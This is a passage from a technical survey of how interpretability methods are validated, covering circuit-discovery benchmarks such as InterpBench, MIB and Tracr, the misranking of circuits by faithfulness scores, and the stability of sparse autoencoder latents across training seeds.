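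Real methods can fail in less obvious ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. An analyst who sets $B$ to zero finds that the output still equals $X$, and reports a circuit containing only $A$. This circuit is perfectly faithful by the usual measure, even though it omits $B$. It would probably also pass a randomized control, because $A$ would usually not copy the input in a network with random weights.

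But the circuit is missing half of the mechanism. When $X$ is 0 and the analyst forces $B$ to 1, the network outputs 1, while the reported circuit predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the output correctly under every such intervention. The analyst finds the error by intervening on $B$ in the trained network, and would not have found it by adding more random networks to the comparison.

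## Calibration on networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers can count a method's errors only on a system they already understand. Neither a randomized control nor agreement between methods measures how often a method is wrong.

Jonas and Kording (2017) did this for neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers understand its design completely. When they disabled transistors one at a time, some turned out to be essential for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might report finding a region for Donkey Kong. But the transistors only do simple jobs such as adding binary digits, which aren't specific to any game. Repeating the experiment would not have exposed the mistake, because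 it would have picked out the same transistors every time.

### Programs compiled into weights

Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues presented in 2023, builds a transformer without training it. The researcher writes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP blocks can do, and Tracr computes weights that implement it. One example program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x" at each position. An MLP block marks each position with 1 for an "x" and 0 for anything else, and an attention head in a later layer averages the marks. Because the researcher knows the entire circuit, they can score a circuit-discovery method by how many of the right parts and connections it finds.

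Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and no two features share the same neurons or directions. A discovery method could do well just by keeping whatever isn't zero. Tracr can compress the residual stream to make a network more realistic, but any part that was entirely zero stays that way.

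### Networks trained to follow a circuit

InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow circuits chosen in advance. All but one of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification.

1. Take a reference model that has the desired circuit, and assign each of its parts to a part of the new network. The new network has spare heads that correspond to nothing in the circuit.
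2. Choose two inputs. Run the reference model on the first, but give one part the value it takes on the second. Do the same to the corresponding part of the new network, and penalize any difference between the two outputs.
3. Swap the activation of a spare part in the same way, and penalize the new network if its answer changes.
4. Run the new network normally and penalize wrong answers.
5. Continue until the network passes both kinds of swap test every time on separate validation data.

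An earlier training method left out step 3. Suppose the reference model computes $3x + 2$. The new network could compute $3x$ in the assigned part, $x$ in one spare part and $2 - x$ in another. Its answers would always be right, and swapping the assigned part would always have the predicted effect. But swapping either spare part would change the answer, so the circuit would not be the whole mechanism.

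Gupta and colleagues scored five discovery methods on 16 of these networks by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing scores 0.5. One method was ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' search procedure, which patches edges one at a time and drops those that make little difference. Another was subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. Conmy and colleagues had compared the two, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, and could not tell which was better. On InterpBench, a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than one from subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but its variant with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

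InterpBench networks are more realistic than compiled ones. Their weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network, and ACDC's behavior on them is closer to its behavior on such a network. But they are tiny, and each one performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues also accept that the specified circuits may not be entirely correct. When they replaced activations with averages, only parts inside the circuits mattered, as intended, but some parts outside mattered too when they used zeros. They note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

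Most benchmarks of this kind test whether a method can find a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can also explain what the parts of a circuit do.

### Planted features and planted shortcuts

InterpBench networks have too few features for a useful test of SAEs, so researchers instead generate artificial activations by choosing a set of directions and adding up a few of them at a time. They train an SAE on these activations and count how many of the original directions it recovers.

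*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment with 128 planted directions. A direction counted as recovered if a latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to it. The number recovered depended on the settings, and nobody knows the right settings for a real network. TopK, a common type of SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, recovered 126 directions (98.4%) when that number was 20, but only 30 (23.4%) when it was 50. Another training method, which relies on assumptions about how often features occur, recovered all 128 when its settings covered the full range of frequencies, and 5 when they did not.

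These tests are the least realistic, because the data have exactly the structure that SAEs assume. An SAE that fails even here has a serious problem, but one that succeeds could still fail on a network that stores information differently. (Synthetic data of this kind also help explain why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree.)

To test attribution methods, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data. They might insert a made-up word into some film reviews and let it determine the label. After training, they add and remove the word to check that the classifier relies on it, and then see whether the attribution method ranks it first. Researchers can also plant a backdoor, a trigger that makes the network give an answer they chose. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) ran shortcut tests on text classifiers in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* Some of the most popular attribution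 methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, while the plain size of the gradient, which many researchers had dismissed as too crude, worked very well for BERT.

Such a test can use a large, ordinary network, but the researcher knows only that the planted word decides the label. The test cannot check a method's findings about reviews without the word, or about the route the information takes through the network. A single decisive word is also easier to find than a weak influence spread over a whole sentence.

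### Current results on MIB

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares methods on a public leaderboard. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and tasks such as indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It also includes InterpBench, where the true circuits are known. Nobody knows the true circuits in the four language models, so MIB scores faithfulness for those.

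Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the network's edges, where 0 means no better than ablating everything and 1 means the same logit difference as the full network. MIB summarizes a method's circuits of different sizes with two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits do the task more strongly. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0 when the circuits match the network exactly.

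*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on MIB. Averaging four existing methods gave some of the best CPR scores, while a method that filtered out edges with inconsistent effects did especially well on CMD. The paper concluded that there was no clear winner. Its baseline results also let readers compare how well methods recover a known circuit with how faithful their circuits are on an ordinary network.

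| Method | Recovery of known circuits in InterpBench (higher is better) | CMD for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution patching, corrupted inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

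The version that uses average activations had the second-best score on the known circuits, but by far the worst CMD of the four real methods. This may be partly because MIB computes CMD with corrupted inputs, which favours methods that also use them in their search. Even so, a good faithfulness score on GPT-2 did not predict a good score on the known circuits.

The leaderboard has changed a lot since then. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that RelP, which uses modified gradients, had the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. In September, MAttr took first place (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Matryoshka attribution*). It learns a single ranking of components by gradient descent, and its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

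A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits did the task far more strongly than the network. CPR averages the circuits' scores and CMD averages the distances of those scores from 1, so their CMD must be at least about 4.6, compared with around 0.7 for a random ranking. MAttr was trained to maximize the logit difference, so the overshooting isn't surprising. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and mostly reflects large circuits. On another measure, based on correct answers and weighted more toward small circuits, MAttr was best or close behind integrated gradients.

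In October, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) presented a method that scores sets of components together. On MIB's public test set, it beat MAttr's published circuits on CMD. It also did better on two new measures: how much removing the circuit damages the task, and how much more it damages that task than others.

A separate MIB track tests whether methods can locate a variable, such as the country a city is in or the carried digit in a sum. Selecting SAE latents worked worse than selecting ordinary activation dimensions for all three city facts tested in Llama-3.1. Two non-linear extensions of DAS raised average accuracy for the country variable from 58% to 70%. But Arad and colleagues warn that these methods need more controls, because a flexible enough map can find a variable the network does not contain, as Sutter and colleagues showed.

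### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Miller and colleagues had already found that faithfulness on ordinary networks depends on the type of ablation. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the faithfulness score can lead researchers to choose the worse of two circuits. They used ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks with published circuits in pretrained models. Three of the four were in GPT-2 small: indirect object identification, forming acronyms, and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a date range with a later year. The fourth was completing Python documentation in a four-layer model.

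They gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness measured how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full network's on 100 prompts. Behaviour measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full network (or, for the greater-than task, a valid year) on 100 other prompts. They replaced everything outside the circuit with values from another prompt, averages or zeros when measuring faithfulness, but always with values from other prompts when measuring behaviour. A misranking is a pair of circuits of the same size in which the one with the lower behaviour score has the higher faithfulness score.

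To test the score without any discovery method, they took the known or published circuits and swapped some of their parts, from a single part up to 75%, for parts outside the circuit. With replacement values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the pretrained tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. The choice of replacement values made a big difference. On greater-than, the rate was 4.4% with values from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit's behaviour was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. On one InterpBench task, 71.7% of edited circuits scored higher than the true circuit on faithfulness with zeros, although their behaviour was worse. But zeros did better than averages on indirect object identification, where edited circuits wrongly outscored the published one 3.9% of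 the time with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method. The table gives the percentage of pairs that faithfulness misranked.

| Discovery method | Pretrained, other prompts | Pretrained, zeros | InterpBench, other prompts | InterpBench, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
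| Edge attribution patching | 15.9 | 44.1 | 7.2 | 29.5 |
| With integrated gradients | 24.4 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 51.9 |
| Subnetwork probing by edges | 13.2 | 42.9 | 16.2 | 38.9 |

The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% in the first column are less serious than they sound, because the misranked pairs differed in behaviour by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, or one or two prompts in a hundred. Some of the reversals are probably noise from using so few prompts. The losses with zeros could be much larger, averaging 11.75 points for subnetwork probing on the pretrained tasks.

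Changing the metric did not solve the problem. Geng and colleagues also calculated faithfulness from logit differences and from probability differences. Across the three types of replacement, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of comparisons between discovered circuits in the pretrained models (1,354 of 15,948). This is unsurprising because all three metrics use the same runs.

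Their explanation is that replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs that the circuit's own parts receive. A circuit may then score higher because it handles unusual inputs well. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both groups of prompts and whose behaviour differed by at least half a percentage point. They restored the full network's normal signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and left the circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair on one group of prompts, then checked the successful ones on the other. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration ranked the better circuit higher on both groups. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the places where outside signals enter was enough.

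This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the wrong rankings. It does not show that restoration is a better way to score circuits, because the search kept whichever restorations worked. Geng and colleagues add that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's behaviour without being the real mechanism, and their results include examples. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits found with integrated gradients matched the network's answers slightly more often, on average, than the true circuit did. On the tenth, both scored 100%. Someone who chose a circuit by behaviour alone would often have rejected the true one.

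### Using a testbed's error rates

Suppose an analyst runs a method on a testbed network with 40 edges in the known circuit and 960 outside it. The method reports 32 of the 40 and 48 of the 960, so its hit rate is 0.8 and its false-positive rate is 0.05. The analyst then uses the same method and threshold on a real network, where perhaps 2% of edges belong to the circuit. If the error rates carry over, the probability that a reported edge belongs is

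$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.25.$$

Now suppose a second method has the same error rates and reports the same edge. If the two methods erred independently, the probability would rise to 0.84. With a testbed, the analyst can check this assumption by counting the edges that both methods report. Independent methods would share about two false edges. If they share 24, the joint false-positive rate is $24/960 = 0.025$. If they also share 26 of the 40 true edges, the joint hit rate is 0.65, and the probability is

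$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.65}{0.02 \times 0.65 + 0.98 \times 0.025} \approx 0.35.$$

The second method adds much less than it seemed to. An analyst who had calibrated each method separately would not have noticed this. The published InterpBench results don't include these counts, because they report the area under the ROC curve, which averages over all thresholds. To get the counts, the analyst would have to run both methods on the benchmark's networks, preferably many, since edges in one network can share the same cause of error.

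### Whether the error rates carry over

Networks built to have a known circuit may lack features that make real ones hard to analyse, such as backup heads. InterpBench's training discourages backups by penalizing a network if another part compensates when an assigned part changes, but GPT-2 small has them. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched heads without controlling for this compensation, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, because the backups took over. When they also held various later heads at their normal values, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups. A method could therefore do very well on InterpBench and still get this order wrong.

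Gupta and colleagues reply that their benchmark sets a minimum standard, since a method that fails on small, simple networks is unlikely to work on large ones. This is reasonable, but a testbed can be unfair to a method. They found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they kept training until every swap test succeeded. That may be why edge attribution patching, which depends on gradients, did so badly.

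Geng and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much error rates change. With values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs of discovered circuits in pretrained models and 8.7% on InterpBench. The tasks and networks also differed, so the ratio of these rates is not a conversion factor, and for subnetwork probing the InterpBench rate was higher. But it would be sensible to check the effect of doubling the false-positive rate. In the example above, the joint rate would become 0.05, and the probability that the edge belongs would fall from 0.35 to 0.21.

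Some errors can be measured on the real network. Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching and developed a correction based on second derivatives that reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1 8B. They also derived a score that estimates, before any exact patching, which components need correcting. This comparison calibrates only the approximation, because exact patching of single heads can itself rank a backup head above the head it replaces.

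## Retraining sparse autoencoders with other seeds

Researchers can test an SAE trained on a real language model by retraining it with a different dictionary seed and checking whether the same latents reappear. Many do not, even though the test is fairly easy to pass. Every run uses the same training objective and usually the same data, so any error these cause will reappear too.

### The procedure

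For an activation vector $x$, an SAE's encoder and decoder compute

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each latent has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines when it is active by giving it a score, and the function $\sigma$ turns the scores into strengths $z$. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction it contributes.

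The two main types of SAE differ in $\sigma$. A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i,$$

where the second term is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all others to zero, so it needs no penalty. If four latents have scores of 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.5, a ReLU SAE keeps the first three, and a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ keeps the first two. If the third score then rises to 1.3, the TopK SAE switches the third latent on and the second one off.

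The test has four steps.

1. Choose a network, a layer, a dataset and the SAE's settings, and train an SAE.
2. Train more SAEs in the same way, changing only the seed that sets their starting weights.
3. Match the latents of different SAEs by the cosine similarity of their vectors.
4. Count how many of the other SAEs contain a match for each latent.

The runs can differ because the training objective has many local minima, and the starting weights affect which one an SAE ends up in.

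### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose released their results in January 2025 and published the final version in 2026 with the same main figures. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order each time. They counted a latent as shared only if one-to-one matching paired it with the same latent in the other SAE by both encoder and decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

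They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia block. About 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of having no partner in each comparison, only $0.58^8 \approx 1\%$ would have been unmatched in all eight. Some latents must therefore be much more likely to recur than others. A curve that levels off above zero also fitted the unmatched share better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many SAEs were added, though nine runs are too few to estimate how many.

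Larger dictionaries and higher values of $k$ reduced the overlap between runs, and longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even when a similar number of latents were active at once. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents recurred, but those studies used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose scored automatic descriptions of the latents on a task where guessing gets 50%. One latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 86.5%. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and was active on odd characters inside words. They chose this example for the contrast, and latents found in more runs scored better on average. But the example shows that one training run can miss a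 pattern that another picks up clearly.

### A reappearance probability for each latent

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each and $k = 64$. They took one SAE as a reference and estimated, for each of its latents, the probability that a new run would contain a match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a decoder vector at cosine} \geq 0.7}{95}.$$

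The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near the average. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They also compared several types of SAE at the same layer. (A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any score below it to zero.)

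| Type of SAE | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. Greater stability does not always mean worse reconstruction, since the JumpReLU SAE explained as much variance as the best TopK SAE and had a third as many unstable latents. Longer training improved stability, but about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

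To see how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero. They measured how much worse the SAE's reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when run on that reconstruction. Unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, versus 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did far less damage on both measures.

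Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, whereas stable ones more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The difference is clear enough that GPT-5 correctly sorted 88% of 100 latents into stable and unstable from their descriptions alone.

Recurrence across seeds also distinguishes a trained model from a randomized one better than interpretability scores do. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still had high interpretability scores.

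### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

A latent may fail to recur because the new SAE has nothing in that part of activation space, or because it covers the same part with different directions. To find out which, Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions each group of latents uses. They put the group's decoder vectors into a matrix, computed its singular values $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, and divided each by their sum to get shares $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ The effective rank is

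$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \log q_j\Big).$$

The effective rank is 3 if the vectors spread evenly over three perpendicular directions, and 1 if they all lie along one line. In GPT-2, where the maximum is 768, the unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for equally large groups of stable latents.

They then took the main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one SAE and measured how well those directions captured the unstable latents in another. They did about as well as the second SAE's own main directions. Much of this overlap is expected by chance because the subspaces are large. A random 450-dimensional subspace would already capture about 59% of the squared length of any set of vectors, so only the excess over that figure is evidence of shared structure.

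A second result avoids this problem. They trained a classifier to recognize unstable latents in one SAE from their decoder vectors alone, and it worked almost as well on SAEs trained with other seeds. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable. Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in the same region of activation space in every run.

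Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show how this could happen. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. They generated activations by adding up eight features at a time, then trained SAEs on them with several seeds. The latents for the 80 general features recurred almost every time, while those for the 20 features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered much the same plane. This shows that crowding many features into a few dimensions is enough to cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable latents in real models may have other causes.

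### Why the two studies report different rates

The average reappearance probability, $\hat{p}_i$ averaged over all latents, is the share of latents that have a match in a typical other run. Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the same kind of figure, so the difference in the number of runs, two in one study and 96 in the other, does not explain the gap between 42% and 75%.

One likely cause is the matching rule. Paulo and Belrose required both the encoder and decoder vectors to match, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors. Allowing several latents to share a partner made little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues used one-to-one matching, they got nearly the same set of matched latents (a Jaccard overlap of 0.978).

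Paulo and Belrose also trained their SAEs on a different model, on an MLP output instead of the residual stream, and with a dictionary twice as large. They used 8 billion training tokens rather than 1 billion, which should have increased the overlap between seeds. Even the effect of dictionary size depends on the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 latents to 65,536, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. To separate the effect of the matching rule from the effects of these differences, someone would have to apply both rules to the same SAEs.

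Dead latents, which are never active, can also distort the rate. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found that in Pythia 70M, 64% of latents recurred in both of two other runs with $k = 64$, but only 3.4% did with $k = 256$. Most latents in the $k = 256$ SAEs were dead. Among the live ones, the rate was about 16%, still far below 64%.

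### Predicting recurrence from a single run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to use six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would recur. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. Activation frequency alone was a weak predictor, at 61%. The best single predictor, at 82%, was crowding, which is the average cosine similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

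Crowded latents recurred more often, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. This may be because a crowded region always contains some latent in the other SAE close enough to pass the threshold, even if it is a different feature. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when the matched latents were active. The typical correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so the matches were real. The higher recurrence of crowded latents is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' account of shared subspaces, which concerns the latents that do not recur.

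Training the classifier still requires SAEs with several seeds, but it can then be used on other models. When trained on Pythia 70M, it scored 82% on Pythia 410M, compared with 83% for a classifier trained on Pythia 410M itself. On GPT-2, it scored 77% after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range, but did worse than chance without rescaling.

### What instability implies

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides activation space in a useful way, but that researchers should not treat its latents as a complete list of the features the network uses. Leask and colleagues had argued in 2025 that latents are not canonical units. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary of that work, the features an SAE finds change with the size of its dictionary. Paulo and Belrose add that a second SAE, trained on the directions of the first, can break the first SAE's latents into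 more specific ones. If features do depend on dictionary size, a latent that recurs across seeds at one size could still disappear at another, and changing only the seed would not reveal this.

Bhalla and colleagues (2026) argue that we should expect seed dependence when a concept has several dimensions. Suppose a network represents places by their position on a map. One SAE might describe the positions with north–south and east–west directions and another with two diagonals, and both would be correct.

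Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), who first made their case in a 2025 position paper, are more optimistic about single latents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, they want researchers to routinely report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and they show that TopK SAEs with well-chosen settings can reach an average similarity of about 0.80 after matching. The share of latents that recur can differ from this average. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other 40% had 0.575, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass a threshold of 0.7.

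Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs in the settings they chose, which conflicts with both studies described above. The conflict is unresolved, but *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports a suggestion from Paulo and Belrose that different numbers of dead latents may explain part of it.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) makes a point that both sides can accept. If two runs give different dictionaries, they cannot both have recovered the one true set of features, so consistency across runs is necessary but not sufficient for finding it.

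### Methods meant to restore stability

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, restrict each direction to a weighted average of fixed points that represent the data. The dictionary is $D = WC$, where $W$ holds the weights and $C$ the points. Fel and colleagues reported that this made dictionaries much more consistent between runs. But Brzozowski and Chung point out that the runs all began with the same dictionary, because the standard procedure initially sets each direction equal to one of the points. The distance between the dictionaries was zero before training and remained zero throughout.

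When Brzozowski and Chung gave SAEs random starting weights and trained them on 50 million tokens, the average distance between two dictionaries (1 minus the cosine similarity of nearest neighbours) was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. They tested one layer of Pythia 160M, so archetypal SAEs might do better elsewhere, but the original comparison had not shown that the restriction makes different runs converge. Paulo and Belrose found a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from the same seed. The shared seed probably helps explain why other researchers could match latents between neighbouring layers.

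Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement. Activations often have a large mean component, and directions close to it have high cosine similarity with one another. Subtracting the mean activation in Pythia 160M reduced the average similarity between the fixed points from 0.36 to 0.002.

*Aligned Training* (2026) proposes reducing variation across seeds by requiring the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to be 1. In an ordinary SAE, many latents have an inner product near zero, and these tend to be hard to interpret. The constraint made dictionaries more similar across seeds in Gemma 2 2B. It also reduced dead latents to almost none and improved reconstruction in both models tested.

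A third approach combines several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It had a slightly higher average interpretability score (0.85 compared with 0.82) but did slightly worse on two tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts. Some of its latents drifted towards less stable directions during the extra training, which suggests these directions help with reconstruction. Selecting latents by recurrence also discards ones like the latent for Supreme Court citations, so the method is better suited to finding dependable latents than to compiling a complete inventory.

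Nelson and colleagues show that even a perfectly stable dictionary would not be enough, because two SAEs with the same dictionary can still activate different latents on the same text. Take three directions in a plane,

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1).$$

The activation $(1, 1)$ equals $d_1 + d_2$ and also equals $\sqrt{2}\, d_3$. One encoder could activate the first two latents, and another only the third. Both would reconstruct the activation perfectly with at most two latents.

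To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues use a condition from signal processing. For some small $\delta$, the dictionary $D$ should satisfy

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \leq \lVert D z \rVert^2 \leq (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2,$$

so that combining latents roughly preserves length. In the example, the difference between the two descriptions is $z = (1, 1, -\sqrt{2})$. It has length 2, but $Dz$ is zero, so the condition fails. Checking every possible combination would take far too long, so they check only pairs of descriptions that occur on real data. If the condition holds, the SAE reconstructs well, and latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations, they prove that different runs will give nearly the same descriptions. They also present a modified TopK SAE, which allows negative strengths among other changes, and report that it is more stable and reconstructs better than the standard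 version.

All these remedies make it harder to test whether agreement between runs reflects the network, because a constraint that forces two runs towards the same answer may account for some of their agreement. An analyst who uses a stabilized SAE should therefore check important latents against a method without that constraint.

### Attribution graphs between seeds

Researchers also use SAEs to build attribution graphs, which trace how latents at one layer influence latents at the next. For each pair of latents, the graph records how much the later one's score would change if the earlier one's strength changed slightly. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested how well these graphs carry over between seeds, using six pairs of TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia 70M. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 32 active at a time.

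Matching latents one to one worked badly, so Li wrote each latent in one SAE as a combination of a few latents in the other. To score the result, Li compared the true graph $A$ with the version $\hat{A}$ reconstructed from the other seed:

$$1 - \frac{\lVert A - \hat{A} \rVert^2}{\lVert A \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. On the whole graph, combinations scored 0.57 and one-to-one matching scored 0.22. Only 20% of the decoder vectors corresponded to a single latent in the other SAE.

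Attribution graphs normally show only the latents that are active on a given text. For the part of the graph involving the first SAE's active latents, the score was 0.85 when Li used every latent in the second SAE, but 0.47 when Li used only the active ones. Much of the missing structure was in latents that had narrowly missed the TopK cutoff. Restoring the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop in score, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%.

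Two graphs can therefore look very different even when their SAEs contain much the same information. Comparisons of graphs between seeds should include the latents just below the cutoff. This applies to TopK SAEs in one small model, and a ReLU SAE has no such jump at its cutoff.

Li also trained two pairs of SAEs from the same starting weights but with the training data in different orders. Restricting the graph to active latents reduced their score by 0.34, nearly as much as the 0.38 drop for pairs trained with different seeds. Data order is therefore another arbitrary choice that can change the results. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept it fixed, so their recurrence rates may be too high.

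### What to report for a single feature

A study that rests on one latent should give readers enough detail to judge whether another run would have found it:

- the number of other runs that contained a match, the total number of runs, and whether they differed in starting weights, data order or both
- the matching rule, including whether it compared encoder vectors as well as decoder vectors, and the result at more than one threshold (*PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports matches at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9)
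- whether the matched latents are active on the same tokens and have the same effect when ablated, since Lim and colleagues note that shared activity does not establish a shared causal role
- the type of SAE, its dictionary size, the number of latents active at once and the amount of training data
- how the study treated dead latents, if it also gives a recurrence rate for the whole dictionary. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, counts a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

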